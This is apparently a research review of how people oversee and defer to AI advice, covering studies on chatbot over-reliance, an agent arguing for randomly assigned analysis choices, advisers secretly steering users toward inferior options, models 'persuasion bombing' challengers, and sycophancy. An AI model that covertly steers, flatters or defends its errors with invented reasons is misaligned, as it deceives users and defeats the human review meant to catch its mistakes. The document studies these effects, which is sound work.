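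The only new results are the reported significance levels and the accuracy of the two interface groups, and the accuracy figures are hard to reconcile with the other results. By the same calculation as before, 71% accuracy and 89% agreement would mean that chat users overruled a fifth of the wrong alerts. Yet an RSR of 11% means that they kept only about one in nine of their correct first answers when the advice was wrong. Even if the accuracy figures are right, a three-point gap between groups of 19 people could easily be due to chance. These figures are the only support here for the claim that both interfaces improve accuracy, and the loan experiment is the only one left to show how chat compares with dashboards.

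### Chatbots and web search

For most office workers, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is a search engine. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) had 90 people choose delivery vehicles by finding which SUV in each of five pairs had more cargo space for its length. One group used a conventional search engine, and the other used a tool based on GPT-3.5 that answered in sentences.

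The tool cut the time per choice from 3.4 minutes to 1.6, and people liked it more (4.4 out of 5, against 3.1). Both groups were right more than 90% of the time on the first four pairs. The researchers had picked the fifth pair because the tool tended to get it wrong, mixing up one vehicle's cargo space with the seats up and with the seats down. On that pair, 93% of the search group chose correctly, compared with 47% of the group with the tool.

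That 47% depended entirely on what people typed. Of the 51 people with the tool, the 27 who received a wrong answer all chose the wrong vehicle, and the 24 who received a right answer all chose the right one. None of the 27 asked again about either vehicle, so no one caught the error. Those who did well had usually asked differently. All 11 people who sent four or more queries got correct figures, whereas most of those misled by a single query had pasted in the whole question. Splitting up the problem changed the tool's answers but didn't make anyone better at spotting a wrong one.

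The 47% figure comes from one item, chosen because the tool failed on it, so it does not measure how often such tools mislead people. Spatharioti and colleagues built the tool to refuse follow-up questions in order to compare direct answers with lists of links, so the experiment did not test conversation. A search page can show that sources disagree, which a single answer hides. In a second experiment, colouring doubtful numbers red about doubled accuracy on the hard item, which suggests that people would have checked if prompted.

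Studies with real chatbots show a similar difference between average performance and performance when the answer is wrong. NIM's *How generative AI is transforming consumer decision making* describes an experiment in which 1,503 Americans chose the best of three smartphones or theme parks with either ChatGPT or Google as their main tool. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) summarises what seems to be the same experiment, by Kaiser and colleagues, in which chatbot users visited fewer outside websites and did no worse. The paper also describes a study by Liang and colleagues in which people did 24 tasks with Bing Chat and Bing Search. They performed equally well with both but felt more successful with the chatbot.

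In another experiment from the same review, Si and colleagues had people check factual claims with ChatGPT or with passages from Wikipedia. The ChatGPT users were faster and about as accurate overall, but their accuracy dropped when ChatGPT's explanation was wrong.

People who use a chatbot can normally search the web too, so the chatbot's errors might matter less. Yazan and colleagues tested this with 199 people who answered six factual questions, such as which non-primate animals first recognised themselves in a mirror. A chatbot built on GPT-4.1 showed its answer to each question at the start, and three of the six answers each person saw were wrong. People could click a button to search Google for the question, and could also use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

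Checking was a habit. Eighty-two people looked at ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots more in general checked less. Participants were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right, although they looked further when they thought a question would be hard for a chatbot. In terms of the earlier calculation, people were not saving their effort for the cases where checking would be worthwhile.

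Visiting more websites was also not associated with higher accuracy. This is partly because the researchers wrote questions about facts on which online sources conflict, and took the wrong answers from misleading search results. One supposedly right answer, the year a country first recognised internet access as a human right, depends on how one reads a legal phrase. A quick search would probably have helped more on ordinary questions.

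People who sent the chatbot more messages were more accurate, and individuals also did better on questions where they wrote more than usual. This is the most encouraging result for dialogue in these experiments, but it is only a correlation. It was not significant for the questions the chatbot got wrong, where people had an error to catch. Almost 60% of people never wrote to the chatbot, so the study mainly shows how people treat a chatbot's first answer.

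According to Yazan and colleagues' summary, Kim and colleagues let people answering medical questions consult other sources as well as a chatbot. Searching the web reduced blind agreement with the chatbot and improved accuracy, but people with the chatbot still checked less and did worse overall than people without AI.

### Losing a right answer in conversation

The danger discussed so far is that people accept a wrong answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) found instead that users did not end up with the right answer even though the model could produce it.

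Doctors wrote ten scenarios about a person with symptoms. The 1,298 participants, all adults in the UK, had to list conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each consulted a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly web search or their own knowledge.

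When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. The control group did about as well as these users at choosing what to do and significantly better at naming a relevant condition, with 1.76 times the odds of doing so.

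In the transcripts, a relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, well below the models' rate when given the full scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that 16 began with incomplete information. In seven of those, the user added symptoms later. The models also misread some messages. Two people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

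An even larger loss came afterwards, as the number of people who listed a relevant condition was only about half the number whose conversation had mentioned one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. People listed fewer conditions, 1.33 on average, but only 39% of those were relevant. That percentage would have been much higher if users had been good at telling sound suggestions from poor ones.

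Many people ignored good advice, so over-reliance is the wrong label for this result. It looks more like the general lack of discernment seen when RAIR and RSR add up to about 1. Conversation also introduces a problem that dashboards mostly avoid, because the user decides what information the assistant receives. An analyst who describes the two pumps from memory instead of uploading the tender documents may leave out an important clause, and then receive a confident answer that doesn't account for it.

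A few participants used the dialogue well by steering the model away from mistakes, and one held back a symptom to test whether the model's suggestions fitted it. But the experiment compared chatbots with people's usual methods, so it cannot separate the effect of conversation from that of the models themselves. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking about missing symptoms. Bean and colleagues also repeated the study with language models playing the patients. The simulated patients did better than real people, and their results were a poor predictor of real people's results, so a developer who tests a new assistant only on simulated users could easily miss the problems real users have.

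### What happens during the conversation

A final score shows whether someone accepted an error, but not how they came to accept it. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a GPT-4 chatbot and recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing and copying of 77 people as they worked with it.

Participants did three tasks, each with a 15-minute limit. They ranked 15 items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, once with a chatbot and once without. They summarised a 700-word science article with a chatbot that introduced 11 small errors, such as saying that sneezing flushes out cells when the article said particles. They also planned a trip to Copenhagen with a chatbot that gave 20 false details, such as wrong admission prices. In the ranking task, the researchers measured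 over-reliance by how much worse people did with the chatbot than without it. In the other two tasks, they counted the planted errors that remained in the finished text.

They then cut the recordings into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds, used software to group similar stretches, and looked for groups associated with high or low over-reliance. In the trip task, people who kept more errors pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, while those who kept fewer pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited what they had pasted. In the ranking task, people who relied heavily on the chatbot went back to it for each item, while others read its answer once and then did the ranking themselves. People who kept fewer errors were also more likely to begin by reading the task carefully, before the chatbot had suggested anything.

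Some participants paused for a long time, typed and deleted a question to the chatbot, and then adopted its answer anyway. One participant who relied heavily on the chatbot said that, after getting a ranking, the next step was to "discuss with her about some controversial points". The chatbot had instructions to defend its errors with convincing made-up reasons, so asking a follow-up question, as a reviewer should, brought more support for the wrong answer.

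This pattern involved only nine people, however, and all the evidence is correlational. Careful people may both read the task first and catch more errors, even if reading it first does not help them catch errors. The method could also easily produce patterns by chance. The software found 154 groups of behaviour, of which Liu and colleagues kept 54, and 18 of those stood out for high or low over-reliance. The researchers gave every stretch of a recording the person's score for the whole task, so they could not tell whether someone was accepting an error at that moment. The patterns might help developers design software that warns users in time, but it would be premature to judge employees by how often they paste.

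### Separating the features of conversation

Each of these comparisons changed more than one thing about the conversation. In the loan experiment, moving from scripted to open chat changed how the explanations were worded, how freely people could ask questions and how they reached each explanation. A few other experiments have been narrower.

According to Yazan and colleagues, Anderl and colleagues (2024) found that people judged information more credible, and were worse at noticing inaccuracies in it, when it came as a conversation rather than as static text like a Wikipedia article. This is probably the clearest evidence that a conversational format can make people worse at checking information even when nobody asks a follow-up question.

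A chatbot's tone may also matter. In their experiment, Yazan and colleagues gave half the participants a warm chatbot, which offered the same answers as the neutral one but added emojis, an opening "Amazing question!" and a friendly offer to continue. Warmth roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer (p = 0.03). It did not significantly reduce accuracy on those questions. Both results are possible because each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's answer could still pick another wrong one. Because the study included so many tests, a single result at p = 0.03 should be replicated.

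Amiot, Charoy and Dinet (2023), in *Whom Do We Trust?*, had 48 people answer 20 questions about wilderness survival in a messaging app with an assistant. Half the participants believed the assistant was a chatbot called COCCO, and half believed it was a colleague called Hugo. In both cases, a researcher wrote or sent all the messages from the same script. The assistant contradicted many of the participants' answers, whether or not those answers were right. Participants followed the supposed chatbot's advice 64% of the time and the supposed human's 31%.

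People also wrote messages more than twice as long to Hugo as to COCCO, gave reasons for their answers more often (75 times against four) and expressed doubt more often (61 times against 15). So when they thought they were talking to a machine, they argued less and deferred more. The label was not the only difference, since COCCO replied in about two seconds and Hugo in about 12, and Hugo's wording was more varied. The experiment also measured deference rather than over-reliance, because people were sometimes right to change their answer when contradicted. Even so, the results undermine the hope that people will scrutinize an assistant that talks like a colleague as closely as they would scrutinize a colleague.

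In the loan experiment, steering the conversation back to a person's own reasons made no clear difference. RSR was 26% with steering and 23% without it. This is a little surprising because the design resembles methods that make people think before accepting advice.

These experiments did not test several features that set today's assistants apart. None varied the number of turns while holding the content constant, compared an assistant that remembers the user with one that doesn't, or involved an agent that acts on the user's behalf. Liu and colleagues tested a chatbot that always defended its errors, but not one that gave in when challenged. A separate line of research covers assistants that openly argue for an answer.

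None of these experiments found that chat raised the share of errors people caught. The closest to a positive result is an earlier study by Slack and colleagues, where most people preferred a chat interface for explanations and performed better with it, according to He and colleagues. But people can perform better without catching more errors. In the loan experiment, the scripted chatbot's users had the highest accuracy of any group, at 67%, because they rejected fewer correct predictions, but they caught less than half as many errors as people who got no explanation.

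The experiment most relevant to the pump analyst is still missing. It would give every reviewer the same wrong recommendation and the documents that disprove it, but let only half of them question the assistant before they sign.

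## Experiments on assistants that argue for an answer

The chatbots in most of those comparisons only answered questions. An assistant can also take a side, give reasons for it and defend it when the user hesitates. *Who's Aligned to Whom* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports an experiment with such an assistant in a situation close to the pump analyst's.

### Analysts and an agent with a random preference

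Fifty people with experience in causal inference (working out from data what caused what) each spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They played the lead analyst for a fictional farming cooperative, whose board had to decide whether to expand or close a paid advisory service for farms. The board wanted to expand the service only if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, but had not said how to measure productivity.

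The analysts therefore had to make four choices before they could answer. 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a detailed account in Chinese, lists the options for each and shows how often analysts chose the one their agent favoured.

| Choice | Options | Chose the agent's option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
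| Weighting | Every farm equally, or larger farms more | 90% |
| Method | Compare changes over time in enrolled and other farms, or compare the two groups directly with statistical adjustment | 82% |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms only, or all members | 81% |

A competent analyst could defend either option in each row, but each choice could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, enough to cross the board's threshold. The fifth decision was the recommendation.

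A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each decision. The agent was instructed to treat that option as its own view, raise it when the work reached that decision, and make the strongest case the data allowed. It was forbidden to lie, invent data or hide unfavourable results, and it could change its position if the evidence clearly went the other way. The analysts did not know about the coin flips or the instructions.

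On average, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. A coin flip set the agent's preference, so an agent with no influence would still have matched half of their choices by chance. If the agent's preference determined a share s of the choices, and the analysts made the rest as they would have anyway, the match rate would be s + (1 − s)/2, which equals 86% when s = 72%. The paper's main estimate is also 72%, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 83%.

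Most analysts did not state a preference before the agent did. In the only 38 cases where they did, they switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed (about 12 of 20) and 6% of the time when it agreed (about one of 18). One analyst read the background material for more than 40 minutes and wrote a detailed plan before turning to the agent. The agent wrote the code, then argued for a different option on two of the choices. The analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation."

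The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Analysts recommended expansion 54% of the time when the agent favoured it and 36% when it did not. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimated the effect at 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The result is compatible with anything from no effect to an effect of roughly 35 points.

The agent may still have influenced the recommendations through the four earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for those choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or close the service. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. Because some analysts recommended a compromise, such as a one-year trial, the 82% seems to be based on fewer than 40 recommendations, and a new sample might give a lower figure. The influence is plausible, though,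 because an analyst's answer depended mostly on whether the estimate cleared the board's threshold, and the agent had already helped to decide the estimate. An assistant that settles how to count the pumps' maintenance costs could likewise decide the purchase before it recommends anything.

### What the 86% can support

The analysts deferred to the assistant rather than over-relying on it, because none of the options was wrong. Deferring on choices like these does no harm if the board only wants a competent analysis, but a board that also wanted the analyst's own view of which farms should count mostly didn't get it.

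The figure also comes from an agent instructed to persuade. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent rarely explained why a competent expert might choose the other option. An ordinary assistant might have less influence. In three experiments on political issues with 76,977 people, Hackenburg, Tappin and their colleagues found that prompting could make language models up to 27% more persuasive. Because every agent in the analysts' experiment argued for an option, the experiment cannot show how much the arguments mattered. An agent that wrote the code for one option without comment might have had nearly the same effect.

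Agents are not neutral even without an assigned preference. KIberblick reports that when Herdağdelen and colleagues ran the agent this way, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) reports experiments in which agents analysed the same numbers differently when the framing changed, often in ways that favoured beliefs they had stated beforehand.

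Everyday use could be worse than the experiment in one respect, because a model's default pushes all analysts the same way instead of splitting them as coin flips do. If five hospitals each hire a consultant to compare the two pumps, and all five consultants use the same assistant, their agreement may provide little more evidence than a single report would.

The study has several limitations, which matter more for the smaller effects than for the main one. The researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had begun. This is very unlikely to have produced a 72-point effect, but it is a reason not to rely on a result at p = 0.069. The study used only one task, with synthetic data. Just under a third of the analysts had at most two years of professional experience in analysis, and all were new to the subject. Wright (2026), in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked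 by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*, suggests that seasoned farmers might have been less willing to go along with the assistant. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect, but with a sample of 50, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between groups.

### Whether the analysts noticed

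After the task, the analysts explained each choice without being able to look back at the conversation. In their answers, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and 15% mentioned the agent. About half (52%) rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Analysts who had followed the agent on all four choices were about as confident in their recommendation as those who had departed from it at least once (71 and 73 out of 100). Wright reports that six participants guessed the study was about AI's influence on decisions, but none suspected a coin flip.

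The evidence does not establish that the expert analysts followed the agent without realising it, although many commentators concluded that they had. According to 新智元, the economist Alex Imas called it a classic case of subconscious manipulation. But the questionnaire asked why the analysts had chosen one option over the other, which calls for a reason rather than the name of whoever suggested it. Someone who learned from a colleague that yield per hectare ignores costs would probably give that as the reason, without mentioning the colleague. The analysts also recalled most of their decisions accurately. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants "were persuaded or went along".

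Nobody could have detected the influence by reading the answers. Turner points out in *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026) that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of how much it influenced them. *Everything but the Software* (2026), a case study of software development, similarly concludes that approval records cannot establish that a person weighed the alternatives independently. The hospital's board has the same problem, because a report full of good reasons reads the same whether the analyst worked them out or adopted them, even if the law holds the analyst responsible either way.

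### The analysts who worked without AI

The researchers recruited 61 analysts, 50 of whom used the agent. The 11 who did not use it took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those who did. Six of the 11 made serious errors of method or coding, compared with three of the 50.

A gap of that size in serious errors is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001 by Fisher's exact test), but the AI may not have caused it. The paper's abstract describes random assignment only for the agent's preferences, and 新智元 reports that the 11 chose to work without AI. People who turn down a coding agent may differ from the rest in skill, habits or motivation, so the comparison cannot show how they would have done with the agent.

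The agent still plausibly prevented many errors, since a model that writes good statistical code should lead to fewer coding mistakes. That help would be valuable, but it would not make the analyst better at checking the agent's work, and the analyst could use less of their own judgement in the same hour.

### Advisers that steer towards a worse option

The agent in the farming study had an honest case to make, but a second experiment gave the adviser the dishonest aim of steering people away from a better option. Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues published the experiment in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 2026, and Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes the design.

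The 233 participants talked to an AI adviser about everyday decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with criticism at work, and rated their options before and after the conversation. Each decision had four options, one of which the researchers had designed to be best. Some participants talked to a neutral adviser. Others talked to one with hidden instructions, under which it earned 100 points if the user ended up with a particular inferior option, 50 for another inferior option and none for the best. A third version of the adviser had the same aim and was also given a set of established influence tactics. The conversations lasted at least ten turns, and the advisers had each user's personality profile.

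The two steering advisers made the odds that people would prefer the inferior option about five to eight times higher. An eightfold increase in odds would turn a 10% chance into 47%. Preferences shifted by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and 20 in the emotional ones.

Most participants still called the steering advisers helpful. In the financial decisions, 87% and 79% found the two steering advisers helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. Some participants mentioned unprompted that the adviser might have an ulterior motive. In the emotional decisions, however, one steering adviser scored 86.5%, almost the same as the neutral adviser's 87.2%. A company that relied on satisfaction surveys to check its assistant would be unlikely to detect this kind of steering.

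Adding explicit influence tactics did not reliably increase the effect. This fits the farming study, where the agent had no such tactics. Choosing which points to raise and giving reasons for one side seem to be enough to produce the effect.

Participants stated preferences in hypothetical decisions and spent no money. They were ordinary users asking for help, with no duty to check the advice and no documents to check it against. A pump analyst who reads the tender documents should be harder to steer. The next section covers trials in which professionals receive factually wrong advice, which are a better guide to how such an analyst would respond.

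### Written reasons for a wrong recommendation

An assistant can argue for an answer through a written explanation, without a conversation. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and their colleagues (2025) tested how such explanations affected people screening real proposals. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 experts and 156 non-experts assessed 48 entries to a global health competition run by MIT Solve, a programme that supports social ventures. GPT-4 recommended passing or rejecting each entry. One group of evaluators worked without AI, another saw only the recommendation, and a third also saw a written rationale for it. They made 3,002 decisions, about 13 each.

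Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* reports that evaluators who never saw the AI's recommendation made decisions that matched it 54% of the time, while both groups who saw it agreed about 75% of the time. The recommendation therefore seems to have changed a little under half of the decisions that would otherwise have gone against it (21 of every 46).

The researchers, quoted in iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, report that recommendations alone improved decisions, while recommendations with explanations did not, "despite inducing higher compliance". APH Networks' *When AI explains its decision, humans may stop thinking independently* quotes a Computerworld report that evaluators were more inclined to defer to an incorrect recommendation when it came with an explanation. Overall agreement was about 75% in both AI groups, so the explanations must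 have changed which recommendations people followed more than how many they followed.

The study counted an answer as incorrect if it disagreed with the judgement of independent human experts, because nobody can know at this stage which health ventures will succeed. If GPT-4 sometimes judged the ventures more accurately than the experts did, a few of the answers counted as incorrect were right.

*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025), an earlier version of the research, gave a more favourable account. It used mouse tracking to measure how closely evaluators engaged with the AI's recommendations to reject a proposal. Those who engaged more overrode the AI more often, especially when they had an explanation to read. Lane took this as a sign of greater scrutiny.

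Both findings could be true. A reader who tests a rationale against the proposal may find the flaw in it, while one in a hurry may see a coherent paragraph and move on. But mouse movements cannot show whether spending longer on the AI's reasons led evaluators to disagree with it. Evaluators who already disagreed may have spent longer on the reasons looking for grounds to reject them.

The explanations in the maze experiments made wrong answers quicker to spot, but a paragraph on why a health venture will fail doesn't, because the evaluator still has to go back to the proposal and judge it.

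### Challenging the assistant

Unlike the evaluators, a reviewer with doubts can object. The working paper *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, by Randazzo, Kellogg, Lifshitz and colleagues, examined how a model responds to objections. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, describes a study of 244 consultants at Boston Consulting Group who used a language model for business analysis. When they challenged its output, the model often argued harder instead of reconsidering, with more appeals to credibility, logic and emotion. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output* adds that the model also flooded users with data and analyses they had not requested. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

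The model's rhetoric is not enough to support Lifshitz's conclusion, in an MIT Sloan article, that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised". A catalogue of persuasive replies shows how the model argued with the consultants, but not how many of them accepted its answer, or how many would have been right to reject it. Giving more reasons when challenged is also the right response if the model's answer is correct.

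Downes also objects that the model, OpenAI's GPT-4 from 2023, is now several generations old, and doubts that the business problem had a correct answer. If it did not, the model was defending its recommendation roughly as a business student would in front of a sceptical professor.

The study's main lesson is that objecting to an answer is a useful test only if the assistant is more likely to defend its right answers than its wrong ones. Suppose it defends 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. An analyst who was 80% sure of a recommendation before objecting should be only 81% sure after the assistant defends it. An eloquent defence may well make the analyst feel much surer than that.

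A reviewer learns no more from an assistant that always backs down when challenged than from one that never does. The model that agreed the Taj Mahal was in Australia is an example of the first kind. To learn something from the reply, the reviewer has to ask for evidence that can be checked independently, such as the page of the tender documents that contains the test result.

### Assistants that agree too readily

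Research on excessive agreement, known as sycophancy, has mostly dealt with personal advice. The best-known study, by Myra Cheng and colleagues, appeared in *Science* in March 2026. Neuroscience News reports that the 11 language models they tested affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports that the models endorsed, on average, 47% of the deceptive, immoral or illegal acts users described, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

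Cheng and colleagues then ran two kinds of experiment with more than 2,400 people. In one, participants imagined themselves in a conflict they had read about, then saw a reply from either an agreeable model or one told to be critical but polite. In the other, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with an agreeable or a less agreeable model. People who got the agreeable model became more convinced that they were right. *Artificial intelligence flatters users into bad behavior* (Petrova, 2026) reports that they also became less willing to apologise. Part of the gap in the first experiment may come from the critical model's criticism rather than the agreeable model's flattery.

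Participants didn't recognise the flattery as bias. The United Nations University reports that they rated both kinds of model as equally objective. They also tended to find the agreeable answers more trustworthy, according to HealthDay's *Want a Bootlicking Yes Man* (2026).

These were quarrels between people, where there may be no correct answer, and a consultant with a spreadsheet might react differently. But the concern about professional review rests on logic as well as psychology. An assistant can leave a board with only one party's judgement when the board believes that two have looked at the question. This happens when the assistant argues an analyst into its view, because the analyst then signs off on the assistant's opinion. It also happens when the assistant agrees with whatever the analyst already thinks, because the board takes that agreement for a second opinion.

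An assistant's agreement is weaker evidence when the assistant tends to agree whether or not the user is right. Suppose the analyst is 70% sure that pump A is safer and asks the assistant whether it agrees. If the assistant forms its view independently and is right 80% of the time, its agreement should make the analyst 90% sure. If it instead agrees 90% of the time when the analyst is right and 80% of the time when the analyst is wrong, its agreement should make the analyst only 72% sure. An analyst who mistakes the second assistant for the first will feel justified in stopping checks much too early.

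Knowing that an AI tends to say what users want to hear only partly protects them. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* models an AI that is better informed than its user but also has an incentive to please them. A sophisticated user can correct for the predictable slant, but still learns less than they would from a frank adviser because the AI's messages depend less on the facts. Users who don't see the incentive do worse, since they mistake messages meant to please them for information.

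The problem may grow as assistants learn more about their users. The Scholarly Kitchen's *When Your AI Knows You Too Well* (2026) describes a study that used two weeks of conversations from 38 people to compare models with and without information about the user. Agreement often increased with that information. A condensed profile of the user produced the largest increase for three of the five models, although one model showed no significant change.

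Users may also prefer assistants that agree with them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 95 participants explained their preference among several AI advisers, and 31 said the one they preferred matched their own thinking, values or choices. If a company chose its assistant by asking staff which one they liked, it would therefore be selecting partly for agreement.

Assistants do not always disagree when asked to. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) audited an assistant meant to help people reflect on their decisions. The assistant challenged people in about 1% of turns, whether or not its instructions told it to. Claude Code, by contrast, argued readily when its instructions named an option to defend. So "make the best case for pump B" is probably a better request than "challenge me", though nobody has compared the two directly.

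### Why people defer

These results have three possible explanations, each with different implications for oversight. People may think the assistant's reasons are good, they may want to save effort, or they may not notice the assistant's influence and so not try to correct for it.

People who change their minds after hearing an assistant's argument may well be responding reasonably to good evidence. In the farming study, people who already held a view often changed it after hearing an argument, and most later repeated the argument. Stafford's *Language models are persuasive* cites an experiment on US voters in which the models most often used politeness and evidence to persuade.

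However, an argument can be sound without showing that its conclusion is better than the alternative. On each of the four analytical choices, most analysts chose the option they heard a case for, whichever option it was. Because the case for either option was this persuasive, an analyst who hears only one gets good reasons for that option but no good basis for choosing it over the other.

The evidence that people go along with an assistant to save effort is more circumstantial. According to KIberblick, analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives on 39% of the choices. The agent stated its preference first on 77% of them, so going along was the easiest way to continue. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) observed 20 professionals who thought aloud as they did a data-science test with an agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were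 also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts were more often willing to finish less so they could break the problem down and examine the agent's output. The sample was small and the study did not randomly assign how much each person delegated, so it does not establish that delegating more caused these results.

The clearest evidence of unnoticed influence comes from outside AI. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated asking prices. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but the prices swayed their valuations as much as the students'. The students admitted this, while most of the agents denied it and credited the features of the property and their own professional judgement. The analysts' explanations look similar, except that they left the influence out rather than denying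 it.

Unlike the other two explanations, unnoticed influence explains why people fail to correct for the agent's influence more than why that influence works. A person can be persuaded by a good argument, or go along to save time, and in either case later forget where the idea came from.

A variation on the farming study could separate the three explanations. It would keep the coin flips and randomise two other things. Half the agents would give reasons for their preferred option, and half would state only the preference. Separately, half the analysts would get finished code for both options, so that either choice took one click, while the rest would have to ask for the option the agent did not favour. If reasons drive deference, analysts whose agent gives none should defer less, and if effort drives it, analysts who get code for both options should. Detecting a drop in the match rate from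 86% to 66% would take only about 70 independent decisions per group, although four decisions by the same analyst count for less than four by different analysts.

After the analysts finished, the researchers would measure awareness by telling them about the coin flips and asking how likely they would have been to make each choice if the agent had argued for the other option. In the original experiment, the right answer averaged about 28%, the share of choices that the coin flips did not settle. If analysts in the new study said 80% when the true figure was still near 28%, that would be far better evidence of unnoticed influence than their failure to mention the agent.

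## Trials in which professionals receive right and wrong advice

To test whether trained people catch an assistant's mistakes, researchers need to know where the mistakes are and have enough of them to count, and ordinary use provides neither. If an assistant is wrong 5% of the time, a physician who works through six cases with it will usually see no errors. Researchers therefore take sound advice, introduce errors into some of it, and randomly assign who gets the altered version. Everyone works on the same cases, so any difference between the groups beyond chance comes from the altered advice.

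Researchers can also use cases that the AI actually got wrong, instead of planting errors. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* describes a trial of this kind from January 2021, with 22 physicians and 16 written cases. In eight cases, the AI's list of ten possible diagnoses left out the right one. Such errors are more natural than planted ones, but cases that an AI gets wrong may also be harder for people, so the wrong advice may not be the cause of a low score on them.

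Both methods expose participants to far more errors than they would see at work, which may make them more cautious. The results show how people respond to errors but are little help in estimating how often they will encounter them.

Medicine supplies most of these trials, probably because it has written cases with agreed diagnoses, established ways of scoring them and a long history of randomised trials. There is no comparable stock of tender reports with known right answers for testing pump analysts. Hospitals also have a practical reason to want to know how well professionals judge the advice they receive. AHRQ, the US government's healthcare research agency, points out that keeping a human in the loop assumes that people review AI output effectively and consistently, which is not always true.

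### Physicians trained to use AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Ihsan Qazi and his colleagues ran in mid-2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o or ignore them and use conventional resources. Half the physicians were offered accurate recommendations for every case, while the other half were offered recommendations with errors planted in three of the six.

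*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of the errors. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids, weakness that worsened during the day, and antibodies that pointed to myasthenia gravis. The altered recommendation gave the diagnosis as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a usually fatal disease, and cited an electrical muscle test that was not in the case. A physician could have caught the error by looking for that test in the file.

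Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They gave credit for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and sensible next steps. The group with accurate advice averaged 84.9% and the group with planted errors 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with accurate advice and 76.1% with planted errors.

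These averages seem to cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the physicians whose advice included planted errors must have chosen the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases where the advice was bad. That is a large drop from 90.5%, but it also means that in most of those cases they either resisted the bad advice or never looked at it. By comparison, people in the loan experiment caught between 7% and 30% of the model's errors.

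With the trial's catch rate of about 62% and false override rate of up to 10%, such physicians would improve on an assistant that is wrong more than about 13% of the time and make a more accurate one worse. This threshold is only a rough guide, since some of the planted errors may have left the main diagnosis intact. As Bihorac notes, the trial also cannot show whether the training helped, because everyone had taken the course.

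Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that wrong information harms reasoning whatever its source. A physician who reads a colleague's mistaken note may well do worse too. If that explains the result, the 14-point difference is an effect of misinformation from any source, and "automation bias" is the wrong name for it.

The trial cannot resolve this objection because it had no unassisted physicians. Its public registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), lists two groups, both with access to ChatGPT-4o. A summary of a talk by Qazi (2026), *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?*, mistakenly describes the drop as "relative to unassisted physicians".

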